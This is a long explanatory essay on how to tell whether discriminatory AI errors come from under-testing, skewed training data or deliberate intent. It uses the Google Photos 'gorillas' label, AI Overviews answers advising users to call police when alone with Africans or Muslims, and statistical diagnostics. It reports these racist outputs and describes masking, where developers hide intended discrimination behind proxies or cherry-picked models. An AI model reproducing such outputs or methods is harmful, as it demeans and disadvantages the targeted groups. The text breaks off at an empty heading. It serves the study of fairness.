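# Under-testing, dataset bias and intent as causes of discriminatory model errors, and how evidence tells them apart

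## Three explanations for the same discriminatory output

A discriminatory error is a wrong or harmful output of a computer system that affects members of one social group more often or more severely than others. A face-matching program makes such errors if it confuses Black strangers with each other more often than white strangers. So does a chatbot that gives alarming advice about one nationality and friendly advice about another. When such an error becomes public, people usually blame too little testing, skewed training data or a prejudiced person. Any of these can cause the same output, so it is rarely possible to identify the cause from the output alone.

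### The Google Photos incident

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, sorted users' pictures into folders with names such as "dogs" or "birthday party". On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, noticed a folder named "gorillas" in his app. According to Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, it held more than 80 photos from a concert the year before, of a friend who, like Alciné, is Black. The label repeated an old racist insult. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and said the app did this only with his photos of this one friend. WBEZ's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that the app had labelled his brother's graduation correctly.

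Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network Google+, replied within hours, apologised, and asked permission to examine the photos. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that the first fix did not work. Google then stopped applying the gorilla label to any photo. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that the label was still missing. For The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reporters ran 44 images through the app. The app found cats, kangaroos and lemurs, but no gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman told the paper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The block stopped the insulting labels, but it also removed the only way outsiders had of checking whether the underlying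 fault remained.

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the company had trained the system on too few photos of Black people. They also said that Google had too few employees test the feature before releasing it to the public, and so missed the problem.

In the days after the tweet, Zunger instead attributed the error to partly hidden faces and to the different processing that different skin tones and lighting require, according to Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015). He also said that the software used to tag people of all races as dogs. In an essay about two years later, after leaving Google, he wrote that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races, and that the system had labelled white people as dogs and seals. He contrasted this with HP's face-tracking webcams, which failed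 to detect some dark-skinned users and whose makers, he wrote, had trained them only on white faces.

Zunger was close to the work, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the story. He published no images of the seal labels and no figures for how often they occurred, so readers can't tell from his essay whether white users met such errors as often as Black users or far less often. A collection with "a wide range" of people can include every race and still have too few images of one, or show its members mainly in bad light. Zunger granted that the usual standards for a good photograph favour white faces, and in 2015 he promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces as one of the long-term fixes, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. On this evidence, the two accounts disagree less than they seem to, though they do conflict over how well the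 data covered Black people.

Public suspicion fell on the people who built the app. USA Today quoted Charles Pulliam-Moore, a reporter at the media outlet Fusion, who thought such things would happen less often if technology companies hired more engineers of colour. African Americans then made up 2% of Google's workforce. This complaint was mostly about who had not been hired, which is different from accusing an engineer of wanting the result. Alciné has since made a broader version of it in *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* (2025), which responds to those who defended Google by pointing to its efforts to collect diverse photos. He argues that collecting enough of them to satisfy internal quality checks does not stop engineers from repeating assumptions they inherited. His example is photographic film, which manufacturers designed around white skin and, by his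 account, improved only when the chocolate industry needed it.

### How a model learns from examples

Nobody at Google wrote rules for recognizing a gorilla, as programmers would in an ordinary program. The app relied on a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. In training, software feeds the network a photo as a grid of pixel values, and the network computes a score for every possible label. The software compares those scores with the label a person recorded for the photo, then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have raised that label's score. After many repetitions, the network scores most of its training photos correctly. The developers then apply it to new photos, where it can succeed only if the patterns it learned still hold.

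What the procedure drives down is, in the usual set-up, an average. Suppose the training photos show two groups of people, A and B, who make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the collection, and the network's error on each is $L_A$ and $L_B$. Training then reduces

$$L = p_A L_A + p_B L_B$$

If group B makes up 2% of the photos, halving its error from 40% to 20% lowers the average error by 0.4 percentage points. Cutting group A's error by about 0.4 points has the same effect. A large network may have enough capacity to fit both groups, but a handful of faces still represents the rest of the group poorly.

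The average also counts every mistake equally unless the developers decide otherwise. The BBC noted that Google Photos had been tagging dogs as horses that May, and a typical training procedure penalises that mistake as much as tagging a person as a gorilla. Tagging a person as a gorilla is worse because of a history that no collection of labelled photos contains. This is why the definition of a discriminatory error includes the words "or more heavily". Even if the app had mislabelled white and Black users at the same rate, tagging white users as seals would not have done the same harm as tagging Black users as gorillas. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the technique, told WBEZ that people would have to explain such mistakes to the machine through thousands or millions of examples, and that companies using it had to accept that there would be mistakes.

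Dataset bias is a skew in the training data, either in who is represented or in how people have labelled the examples. The former Google employees described under-representation, in which a group has too few examples or the examples are too poor. Metz reported a case from Clarifai, a New York start-up that sold image recognition. In 2017 Deborah Raji, who worked there, scrolled through the company's training images of faces and realised that more than 80% were of white people, and that more than 70% of those were male. Label bias means that the recorded answers are skewed against a group. For example, a company might train a hiring model on performance ratings from managers who have marked women's work down for years.

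A dataset can be skewed in subtler ways than having too few pictures of one group. Clarifai trained a pornography filter on images from pornography sites and harmless images from stock photo agencies. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, so the filter learned to treat Black people as a sign of pornography. Correct labels would not have prevented this, and adding more pictures of Black people to the pornographic images would have made it worse.

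Some discriminatory outputs come instead from design choices about the list of categories, the camera, or the score at which the app displays a label. An app without a gorilla category cannot label anyone a gorilla, and a designer can require the score for "person" to be very low before the app shows the name of any ape. A model can also produce discriminatory output without having learned badly. A Google manager acknowledged in a statement to the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that an accurate model may learn, or even amplify, biases already in the data. The group published the statement in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

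### How developers test it before release

Developers normally hold back part of their labelled pictures, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. If the collection has few Black faces, the part they hold back has few as well, and a high error rate on those faces adds little to the total. Developers won't see the error gap, the difference in error rate between two groups on the same task, unless someone calculates it.

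A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photo. Metz reported that they were wrong about 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, while IBM's service was wrong 35% of the time for women with dark skin. At those rates, IBM's service would make about 27 mistakes on a test set with 950 photos of lighter-skinned men and 50 of darker-skinned women. The overall error would be 2.7%, and the developers would probably be pleased. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, or reporting the results for each group separately.

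The kind of error also matters. In police face searches, the false positive identification rate is a central measure because a false match can point police to an innocent person. This rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match.

After the automated count, staff usually try the product themselves, and the former Google employees found this stage inadequate. Under-testing means releasing a system without tests that could have revealed the failure. Test coverage is the share of relevant groups, conditions and inputs that the tests include. A team can run a million tests and still under-test if they all cover the same conditions.

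One form of under-testing is neglecting corner cases, which are rare inputs, or rare combinations of ordinary conditions, on which a system may fail. Zunger's 2015 explanation describes such a case. Partly hidden faces, dark skin and awkward lighting are each common, but a test set might contain very few photos that combine all three. Such photos can still be common for a user. Alciné had more than 80 from one concert, so calling the combination rare may just restate its under-representation in the developers' data.

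Testing cannot catch every error, so one that reaches the public does not by itself prove that the testing was careless. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface.

### Where a person's prejudice can enter

Intent here means that someone wants a group to be treated differently, whether or not out of hostility. A manager who wants older applicants screened out because he thinks they are expensive has intent, even if he likes them.

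Someone who wants a system to discriminate can build that aim into it in several ways. The most obvious is a rule in the code that overrides the model's output. Google's block on the gorilla label is a harmless example of such a rule, which people chose deliberately and a company spokesman explained. A chatbot's operator can add standing instructions to every user's question, and those instructions could single out a group. A labeller who marks Black faces as "threatening" puts his own opinion into the training data, possibly without anyone at the company knowing. Developers can also discriminate through their choice of features, the facts about each person that the model receives. A lender who wants to avoid Black borrowers can leave out race and include postcode, which in a segregated city carries much of the same information.

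A lender with no wish to discriminate might still include postcode in its model because it helps predict defaults. Deliberate and accidental discrimination both arise through data or design, so a skewed label or suspicious feature does not show that anyone intended the result. A written rule that names a group is harder to explain as an accident.

Knowing tolerance falls between intent and innocence. It means keeping a system in use after learning of its error gap, without wanting the gap but accepting the harm for now, perhaps by doing nothing. Identifying it depends on when someone knew of the gap and what they did next. Google disabled the gorilla label soon after Alciné's tweet, so its conduct from then on does not fit the description, at least for that label. That does not show whether anyone there knew before the tweet, though the former employees said that the company had failed to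 uncover the problem. Metz's account of Clarifai describes ignorance instead. Most of the people choosing the company's training data were white men, and Metz wrote that for this reason they did not realise it was biased. That is a judgement about what they were thinking, and the percentages that Raji found cannot confirm it. US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination on a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

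### Origin, escape point and state of mind

Alciné's best-known reply to Google was "I understand HOW this happens; the problem is moreso on the WHY." Much of the argument about discriminatory errors comes from treating how they happen and why they happen as one question.

Quality engineers have long distinguished the cause of a defect from the failure to detect it. The Eight Disciplines method (8D), which Ford developed in the 1980s to trace manufacturing defects, requires a team to identify both what produced the defect and which check should have caught it before choosing a remedy. Suppose a brake hose cracks on the road because the factory cured the rubber at too high a temperature, and the final pressure test was too short to expose the weakness. Correcting only the temperature would prevent this crack but leave the test too short to catch the next fault, while lengthening only the test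 would catch bad hoses but not stop the factory from making them.

For a model, the origin of an error is whatever made the system produce it, and the escape point is the check that should have caught it before release but did not. Skewed data and poor design are possible origins. Under-testing belongs to the escape point, since a lack of tests does not make a network mistake a person for an ape. It is still fair to call under-testing a cause of the harm, because an adequate test would have prevented it.

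An unnamed former Google employee told The New York Times that, some years after the Photos incident, the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals. Internal testing caught the error, and Google rushed out a fix before customers had the product. The story rests on that one source. If it is right, Google made much the same kind of error twice, and the difference was that testing caught the second one before release.

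Intent, knowing tolerance and ignorance are states of mind, and they don't explain where an error originated or how it escaped detection. Somebody may skew a dataset by accident or on purpose, and a team may skip a test because nobody thought of it or because somebody feared what it would show. Tracing an error to the data therefore doesn't clear anyone, and an engineer still has to find out what to repair even if nobody meant harm. The complaint about Google's workforce bears on both the origin and the escape point, and it doesn't require anyone to have been a bigot. A more varied staff might have chosen other photos, or might have noticed the folder while trying out the app.

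The former employees' two statements address different questions, so both can be true, even if everybody at Google was appalled. Zunger and the former employees do disagree about the make-up of the training data. Neither side gave a count of the training photos by race, which is the obvious evidence to ask for.

### Swapping one word

Outsiders seldom get such counts, but they can run a matched-pair test, which compares the outputs for two inputs that differ only in a group characteristic. The idea is older than machine learning. Researchers have long sent employers pairs of near-identical job applications, one under a typically white name and one under a typically Black name, and compared the replies.

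In August 2026 thousands of people could do the same with a search box. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery about AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above Google's search results. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer included advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (2026), Bhaskar Mitra, a researcher on information retrieval, described getting a similarly hostile answer about being alone with a Muslim, but not when he entered "christian" or "hindu". In France, Euronews used the contrast as a headline, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

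A pair of screenshots is weaker evidence than it looks. Mitra noted that other users had reported harmful answers about other religions and identities, that results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and that Google may be sampling among possible answers, so the same query could produce different text each time. If the system gave an alarming answer with the same probability $p$ whatever the nationality, a single pair would still come out as "police for the Algerian, coffee for the Frenchman" with probability $p(1-p)$, which is one in four when $p$ is one half. People also choose the striking pairs to post. If ten independent pairs were planned in advance, the probability that all of them would show this pattern by chance would be at most about one in a million.

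If the result holds up when repeated, the nationality changes the answer, but the cause is still unknown. The model may have absorbed an association from its training text. AI Overviews also draw on web pages, so a different word may bring in different pages. A safety feature may react to "alone with" plus certain words as if they were a call for help, or somebody may have written a bad instruction. Saliou (2026) narrowed the possibilities a little in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, which repeated and extended the French experiment for the news site Next and reported racist bias in the models of three competing companies. It is more likely that three models picked up similar associations from similar text than that three firms separately wrote the same hostile rule, though someone at one of the firms may already have known about the bias.

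## What error statistics can and cannot separate

A user who swaps one word in a search box sees only the system's answers. Its developers also have the training data, so they can retrain the system on more examples, or with a different kind of model, and measure how the error gap changes. These measurements can narrow down where the gap came from, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone knew of it or wanted it.

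### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split an error gap into parts that call for different remedies. A training set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would have produced a slightly different model. They therefore average each group's error over all the training sets that the developers might have drawn. For group A this gives

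$$\text{error}_A = N_A + S_A + V_A$$

and the gap between groups A and B is

$$\text{gap} = \left|(N_A - N_B) + (S_A - S_B) + (V_A - V_B)\right|$$

The noise, $N$, is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information it receives. If two loan applicants have identical files and only one repays, no model can be right about both. The statistical bias, $S$, is the error of the typical model measured against that best predictor. The typical model gives the average answer, or the majority vote, of the models from all those training sets. Statistical bias is different from both prejudice and dataset bias. The variance, $V$, measures how much individual models differ from the typical one. For squared errors, the three parts add up to the total error. When developers count right and wrong answers instead, the noise and variance terms are weighted, because a model that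 differs from the typical answer can be right when that answer is wrong.

If the gap comes from noise, the developers have to measure something new about people. An underexposed photo may have lost the detail needed to make out a dark-skinned face. More equally dark photos won't restore it, though a better camera might capture it. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap unless it gets more information or does worse than the best possible predictor. If the gap comes from statistical bias, the model is too rigid to fit both groups, and the developers need a different model. If it comes from variance, usually the model had too few examples of one group or that group is more varied than the other, and more examples should help.

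These parts don't match the popular explanations one for one. Under-representation can produce statistical bias as well as variance. Suppose the right answer is 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, but the model can only predict one number for everyone. Training it to minimize squared error makes that number the average, which is 0.1 if 10% of the examples come from B. The squared error is then 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, and adding more examples in the same proportions doesn't change it. With equal proportions, the prediction would be 0.5 and both groups would have an error of 0.25. A model that could distinguish the two groups would be right for everyone. One could fairly blame either the data or the model for the gap, since changing either would have removed it.

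### Learning curves for two groups

A learning curve shows how error falls as the number of training examples, $n$, grows. Chen and colleagues found that curves of the following form fitted each group's error well:

$$\text{error} = a\,n^{-b} + d$$

More data shrinks the term $a\,n^{-b}$. The floor, $d$, is the noise plus whatever statistical bias would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = 0.4$ for both groups, and there are 90,000 examples of group A and 10,000 of group B. For A, $2 \times 90{,}000^{-0.4}$ is about 0.021, and for B, $2 \times 10{,}000^{-0.4}$ is about 0.050. The table shows these figures with the floor added, and how they change if the developers collect another 80,000 examples of group B.

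| Floor for A and B | Examples of B | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 10,000 | 4.1% | 7.0% | 2.9 points |
| 2% and 2% | 90,000 | 4.1% | 4.1% | none |
| 2% and 5% | 10,000 | 4.1% | 10.0% | 5.9 points |
| 2% and 5% | 90,000 | 4.1% | 7.1% | 3.0 points |

If both groups have the same error floor, under-representation accounts for the whole gap. If group B's floor is higher, under-representation accounts for about half the gap, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove the rest. Discarding 80,000 examples of group A would also close the gap when the floors are equal, but only by raising group A's error to 7.0%.

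A single error measurement isn't enough to tell these situations apart. Group B would also have an error of 10.0% if its floor were 2% and the model had only 3,125 examples of it. Counting the photos isn't enough either, because 10,000 photos may reduce the error no more than 3,125 varied ones would if most are near-copies taken in one studio. To see the difference, the developers have to train the model on datasets of several sizes and track how the error changes.

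Chen and colleagues did this for three tasks and got quite different results. In one, the model predicted a book's star rating from the text of a review. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were about books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggested that more reviews of women's books could remove the gap. The error for women's books did fall sharply when the researchers increased the number of those reviews and held the others fixed.

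The results were less clear for intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, where a model predicted from clinical notes which patients would die. White patients made up 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at only about 3%, had the lowest error. Their error was much lower than that of Black patients, who died at nearly the same rate. Among notes about cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the curves suggested that more notes would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories. A count of faces or files by race, which was missing from the Google Photos dispute, would therefore be useful but not decisive.

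The curves should be read with caution because the floor is an extrapolation beyond the data, and a synthetic test by Chen and colleagues showed that it is hard to estimate. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that power-law fits for separate groups changed greatly after small changes in the data. The example above also assumes that the model learns about each group only from that group's examples. In practice, a model may learn much of what it needs about one group from another, which is why *Representation Matters* (2021) fitted curves that depend on both the number of examples from the group and the total number.

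### Estimating the parts

Variance is the easiest part to estimate, using a resampling method called bootstrapping. The developers set aside a test set, then draw $n$ examples at random from the remaining $n$, putting each one back after drawing it, so some repeat and others are left out. They train a model on this resample, repeat the drawing and training perhaps a hundred times, and run every model on the test set. The spread of the predictions for each person, averaged over each group, estimates that group's variance.

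Estimating variance by retraining a model on resampled data requires the training data, the training procedure and enough computing power to run it a hundred times, so an outsider with only the finished model can't do it. The method also measures only the variation that comes from drawing different examples from one collection. If a company took all its photos of a group in a single studio, every resample will draw its photos of that group from that studio, and the estimated variance may be misleadingly small.

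Noise and statistical bias are harder to separate because both remain after the variance is removed. To separate them, developers would need to know how accurate the best possible predictor would be, and they don't have that predictor. Chen and colleagues tried three standard methods for estimating the noise in predictions of whether a person earns more than $50,000. For men, the methods gave upper limits of 4%, 19% and 29%. The second method also gave a lower limit of 10%, well above the first method's upper limit. All three gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

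Comparing two models on the same data is more informative. The noise is the same for both, so if a more flexible model narrows the gap between groups, after allowing for variance, the old model had a statistical bias that hurt one group. If no model narrows it, the cause may be noise, or all the models tried may share a weakness. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) reports the second result for language models. Larger open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) answered more questions correctly, but there was no reliable evidence that size reduced the gap between English and other languages on questions that needed no regional knowledge. Lack of capacity is therefore a doubtful explanation for that gap, but scarce training text in the other languages remains a plausible one.

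Noise can differ between groups even with perfect data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model will often perform unequally when groups differ in their circumstances. Imagine a disease for which patients have either a 5% or a 50% risk, depending on their symptoms and regardless of group. The best predictor misclassifies 5% of low-risk patients and half of high-risk ones. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B are at high risk, the error rates are 9.5% and 27.5%, even with a representative sample and correct labels. Weighting the results so that both groups have the same mix of risks removes the gap, and Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting this weighted evaluation alongside the ordinary one. The 18-point gap is therefore not proof of bad training data, though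 group B still suffers more errors and a doctor may still want a better test for it.

### Gaps that depend on the draw

Most companies train many versions of a model but release one, and its error gap may partly be luck. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much luck there is. They trained 101 models on resamples of the same data and computed, for each person in the test set, the share of pairs of models that agreed. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict "will reoffend" and $B_0$ predict the opposite, this self-consistency is

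$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

It equals 1 when all 101 models agree and about 0.5 when they split 51 to 50.

Models trained on different draws of COMPAS, a widely used dataset on reoffending in the United States, often disagreed. Nearly a quarter of the test cases had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so the predictions for those people were effectively coin tosses. This was about equally common across racial groups. With a simple type of model, the false alarm rate averaged 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8. Individual models, however, had very different error rates for the groups. A researcher who trained a few models and reported one could therefore find a large gap that another draw of the same data would not reproduce.

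Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets come close to equal error rates after accounting for this arbitrariness. Part of that result depends on a system that leaves cases undecided when its models disagree. On an older income dataset, the undecided cases had an error rate near 40%, compared with 8% for the decided ones, and the system left men's cases undecided more often. Someone else would still have to decide those cases. But the COMPAS average of 2.1 points and the finding that single models vary so much do not depend on leaving cases undecided.

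If an error gap between groups disappears or changes sign when the model is retrained on different samples of the data, neither a consistent skew in the data nor intent is needed to explain it. This matters for diagnosing the cause, but not to a person whom the released model misjudges, even if a model trained on another sample would have treated them better.

### Tracing a gap to causes and training examples

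Finding where a gap is largest often suggests a cause. In the income data, Chen and colleagues measured how often the model wrongly placed people who earned more than $50,000 below that level. Among managers and executives, it made this mistake for 41% of the women and 16% of the men, compared with 54% and 46% in all other occupations. They suspected that the recorded facts explained men's managerial pay better than women's, in which case more detail about managerial jobs would help.

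Software can now search for such groups automatically. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search that found patient groups with accuracies from 61% to 92%. The usual comparisons by recorded characteristics revealed smaller differences. The largest disparity in those comparisons was for Black patients, whose accuracy was only three percentage points below average. Results like these help identify which groups to investigate, but they don't establish why accuracy differs.

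*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) describes ExDis, a system that searches a dataset for large subgroups in which a disparity is strong, then for factors that affect the two groups being compared differently. In one example, business and data analysts earn more than back-end developers. Among white people aged 25 to 34, six to eight years of professional coding raises an analyst's pay by an estimated $44,000 and a developer's by only $10,000. The software estimates these effects by comparing people with and without the experience while holding other influences constant. It selects those influences using a causal diagram, which an expert must supply or another program must infer. If the diagram leaves out a common cause, the estimate can be wrong without any warning in the output.

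Other methods trace an error back to particular training examples. The obvious approach is to remove one example, train again and see whether the prediction changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually too expensive, since every example needs its own training run. An influence function approximates the answer from a single trained model. If $L$ is the model's error and $z$ one of its $n$ training examples, removing $z$ changes the error on a test case $t$ by roughly

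$$\Delta L(t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Each $\nabla L$ lists how sensitive the error on that example is to each adjustable number in the model, and $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained values. A large positive result means the model would do worse on $t$ without $z$. *IFFair* (2025) adds up these effects over all members of a group, so developers can find examples that help one group at the expense of another and give them less weight. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) instead addresses label bias, constructing altered versions of the training set to show how skewed labels may have affected the prediction for one person.

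An investigator could use such a list to decide whose labels to examine, but should not assume that everything on it caused the error. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that simply adding up the influence of individual examples treats them as if they acted independently. If the training data contains two copies of a bad photo, removing one may change little because the other remains, while removing both may change a lot. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, add that the same data can yield different models, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in random batches. They therefore try to predict how a change in the data would shift the whole range of likely outputs.

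### Different causes with identical statistics

Some causes would be indistinguishable even with unlimited data. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proves this by constructing two situations with exactly the same statistics. A lending version of its example has two groups of equal size, $A = 1$ and $A = -1$, whose members either repay ($Y = 1$) or default ($Y = -1$).

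In one situation, 88% of group 1 repay and 12% of group −1. The lender sees each applicant's financial activity, $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus random noise. It also sees a stand-in for the group, such as the language the applicant speaks at home. The most accurate score is

$$R = A + X_2$$

so the lender adds a point for members of one group and takes a point from members of the other.

In the other situation, repayment depends only on wealth, $X_3$, which is unevenly spread between the groups:

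$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid X_3 = x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

The most accurate score is now $R = X_3$, and the lender never uses the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues chose the spread of wealth so that group, repayment and score occur together in the same proportions as before. In both situations, members of group −1 who repay have an average score of 0, the same as members of group 1 who default. At every cut-off, each error rate is the same in both situations. An analyst judging the lenders by these results would have to reach the same verdict on both.

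Having the applicants' details doesn't settle the matter either. The data can be constructed so that $X_3$ is the sum of the group stand-in and $X_2$, and an analyst then has to know what the columns mean and which of them causes which. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) makes the same point about university admissions, where the figures alone may not show whether gender affected the decision directly or only the applicant's choice of department. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a theorem that observed data can almost never reveal what would have happened to the same people under different conditions. An experiment on the lender's software would be more informative, because changing only the recorded language in a file would change the score if the lender uses it. Matched-pair tests rely on the same reasoning.

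### Skewed labels that serve as the truth

All these statistics compare a model's answers with recorded ones. If the same prejudice shaped the labels in both the training set and the test set, the comparison can hide the harm completely. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people who would do a job well, and managers have wrongly recorded 250 of those in group B as poor workers. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has an error rate of zero for both groups but rejects 250 capable people. A model that recognised every good worker would appear to make 250 mistakes, all in group B, so developers who relied on these error rates would choose the model that discriminates.

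The noise, statistical bias and variance terms cannot reveal errors in the recorded answers, because the "best possible predictor" behind them is the one that best predicts those answers. Chen and colleagues state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work. Pfohl and colleagues warn that nobody can detect some systematic measurement errors from the observed data without knowing how they arose. The near-equal error rates that Cooper and colleagues found for COMPAS are also relative to the recorded outcomes. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, note that heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods skews crime data against Black Americans.

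Ceccon and colleagues could measure the effect of label bias because they added it to the training labels themselves and left the test labels unaltered. In their experiments, label bias mattered more than under-representation. An investigator of a real system needs another way to check the labels. For example, a second panel of doctors could re-read a sample of scans without knowing the patients' race, or an employer could compare managers' ratings with sales figures. If these checks disagree with the recorded labels mainly for one group, that is evidence of label bias, unless the checks are biased in the same way.

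### Testing, intent and masking

Training computes a model from the data, the design choices and some random numbers. One can write this as

$$\text{model} = T(D, c, s)$$

where $D$ is the data, $c$ the choices, such as which features to include, and $s$ the random numbers. Tests that nobody ran do not appear in this formula, and neither does anyone's reason for choosing $D$ or $c$. Imagine three companies that release the same model with the same six-point gap. One never compared the groups, another saw the gap and released the model anyway, and the third chose its data in order to produce the gap. The models can match in every number.

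Under-testing is a failure at the escape point, where a check should have caught the error, so it leaves no mark of its own on a model. The direct evidence for it is what the company tested and when. A very large gap in error rates between groups can be indirect evidence, because even a modest test by group would probably have exposed it.

Someone who intends to discriminate may hide it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) uses the word "masking" for deliberate discrimination by means that look like ordinary data work. For example, a lender might use postcode in place of race. Postcode is then a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that carries much of the same information.

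Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to guess a person's group from the remaining features. They report the chance that this model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.95 would show that the lender's features can serve as a proxy for race. But in a segregated city, a lender with no interest in race could use the same features and get the same value.

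It is more telling to test whether the proxy improves predictions. If postcode does not improve the prediction of defaults once income and debts are in the model, the lender lacks the usual business reason for including it. This does not prove intent, because companies also keep useless features out of habit. If postcode does improve the prediction, a prejudiced lender can use that to justify including it.

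Inspecting a finished model cannot always rule out behaviour that someone planted in it. Masking does not require an unusual feature or a false label. Given the variation Cooper and colleagues found, a developer could train a hundred models of similar accuracy on the same data and release the one that treats a particular group most harshly. If that model were examined alone, its treatment of the group would look like the result of chance. The developer's results for the other 99, if they still exist, would show that less harsh models were available.

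## Controlled experiments on training data, programmers and labellers

An investigator who has only a finished model must infer how it was made. Researchers can instead train the same kind of model twice, changing only the training photos, and see whether the error gap changes. Such experiments show what effect a suspected cause can have and roughly how strong it is, but not whether that cause was at work in a particular company's product.

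### Equal numbers of faces

A face recognition system turns each photo into a list of numbers and reports that two photos show the same person if the similarity between their lists passes a threshold. If under-representation in the training data fully explained the racial error gaps in these systems, training on equal numbers of people from each group should close those gaps.

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, trained a network from scratch on 1.3 million photos of 28,000 people, with 7,000 people under each of four labels: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They then tested how accurately it could tell whether two new photos showed the same person. It was wrong for 6.62% of the African pairs and 3.33% of the Caucasian pairs, about twice the error rate despite the equal numbers of people in the training data.

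They also trained versions of the network after removing half the people in one group and leaving the other three groups alone. The table shows each group's accuracy when they removed people at random.

| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 96.67% | 94.88% | 94.22% | 93.38% |
| Half the African group removed | 96.08% | 94.28% | 93.82% | 91.92% |
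| Half the Asian group removed | 96.43% | 94.67% | 92.95% | 93.45% |
| Half the Indian group removed | 96.30% | 94.02% | 93.85% | 93.38% |
| Half the Caucasian group removed | 95.60% | 94.63% | 93.80% | 93.48% |

In each case, accuracy fell most for the group that lost examples, so the number of examples does matter. But in the last row, with 3,500 Caucasian and 7,000 African people in the training set, the network was still two points more accurate on Caucasian faces. Including twice as many African people closed only about a third of the gap, and nearly all of that was because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell.

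It also mattered which people remained. Neto and colleagues had a second program rate how confidently it could assign each photo to its labelled group. Accuracy on African faces was 92.78% when they kept the 3,500 African people with the highest ratings and 89.95% when they kept the 3,500 with the lowest. They conclude that equal counts don't make a collection balanced. But for Asian and Caucasian faces, it made almost no difference which half they kept. The ratings are also a strange measure of who represents a group because, as Neto and colleagues acknowledge, a high rating only means that the program can easily sort the photo into that group within this collection.

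The researchers then used the ratings to shrink the whole collection, removing the lowest-rated people from whichever group had the lowest average. With 14,000 people left, accuracy ranged from 90.95% to 92.20% across the groups. This was the smallest gap among these versions, but accuracy was lower for every group, including the African group, than with the full collection. Removing only 1,000 people this way raised accuracy on African faces from 93.38% to 93.77%. Removing 1,000 people at random also raised it to 93.77%, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance, like the variation Cooper and colleagues found among models trained on different draws of the same data.

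### Which test, and which kind of error

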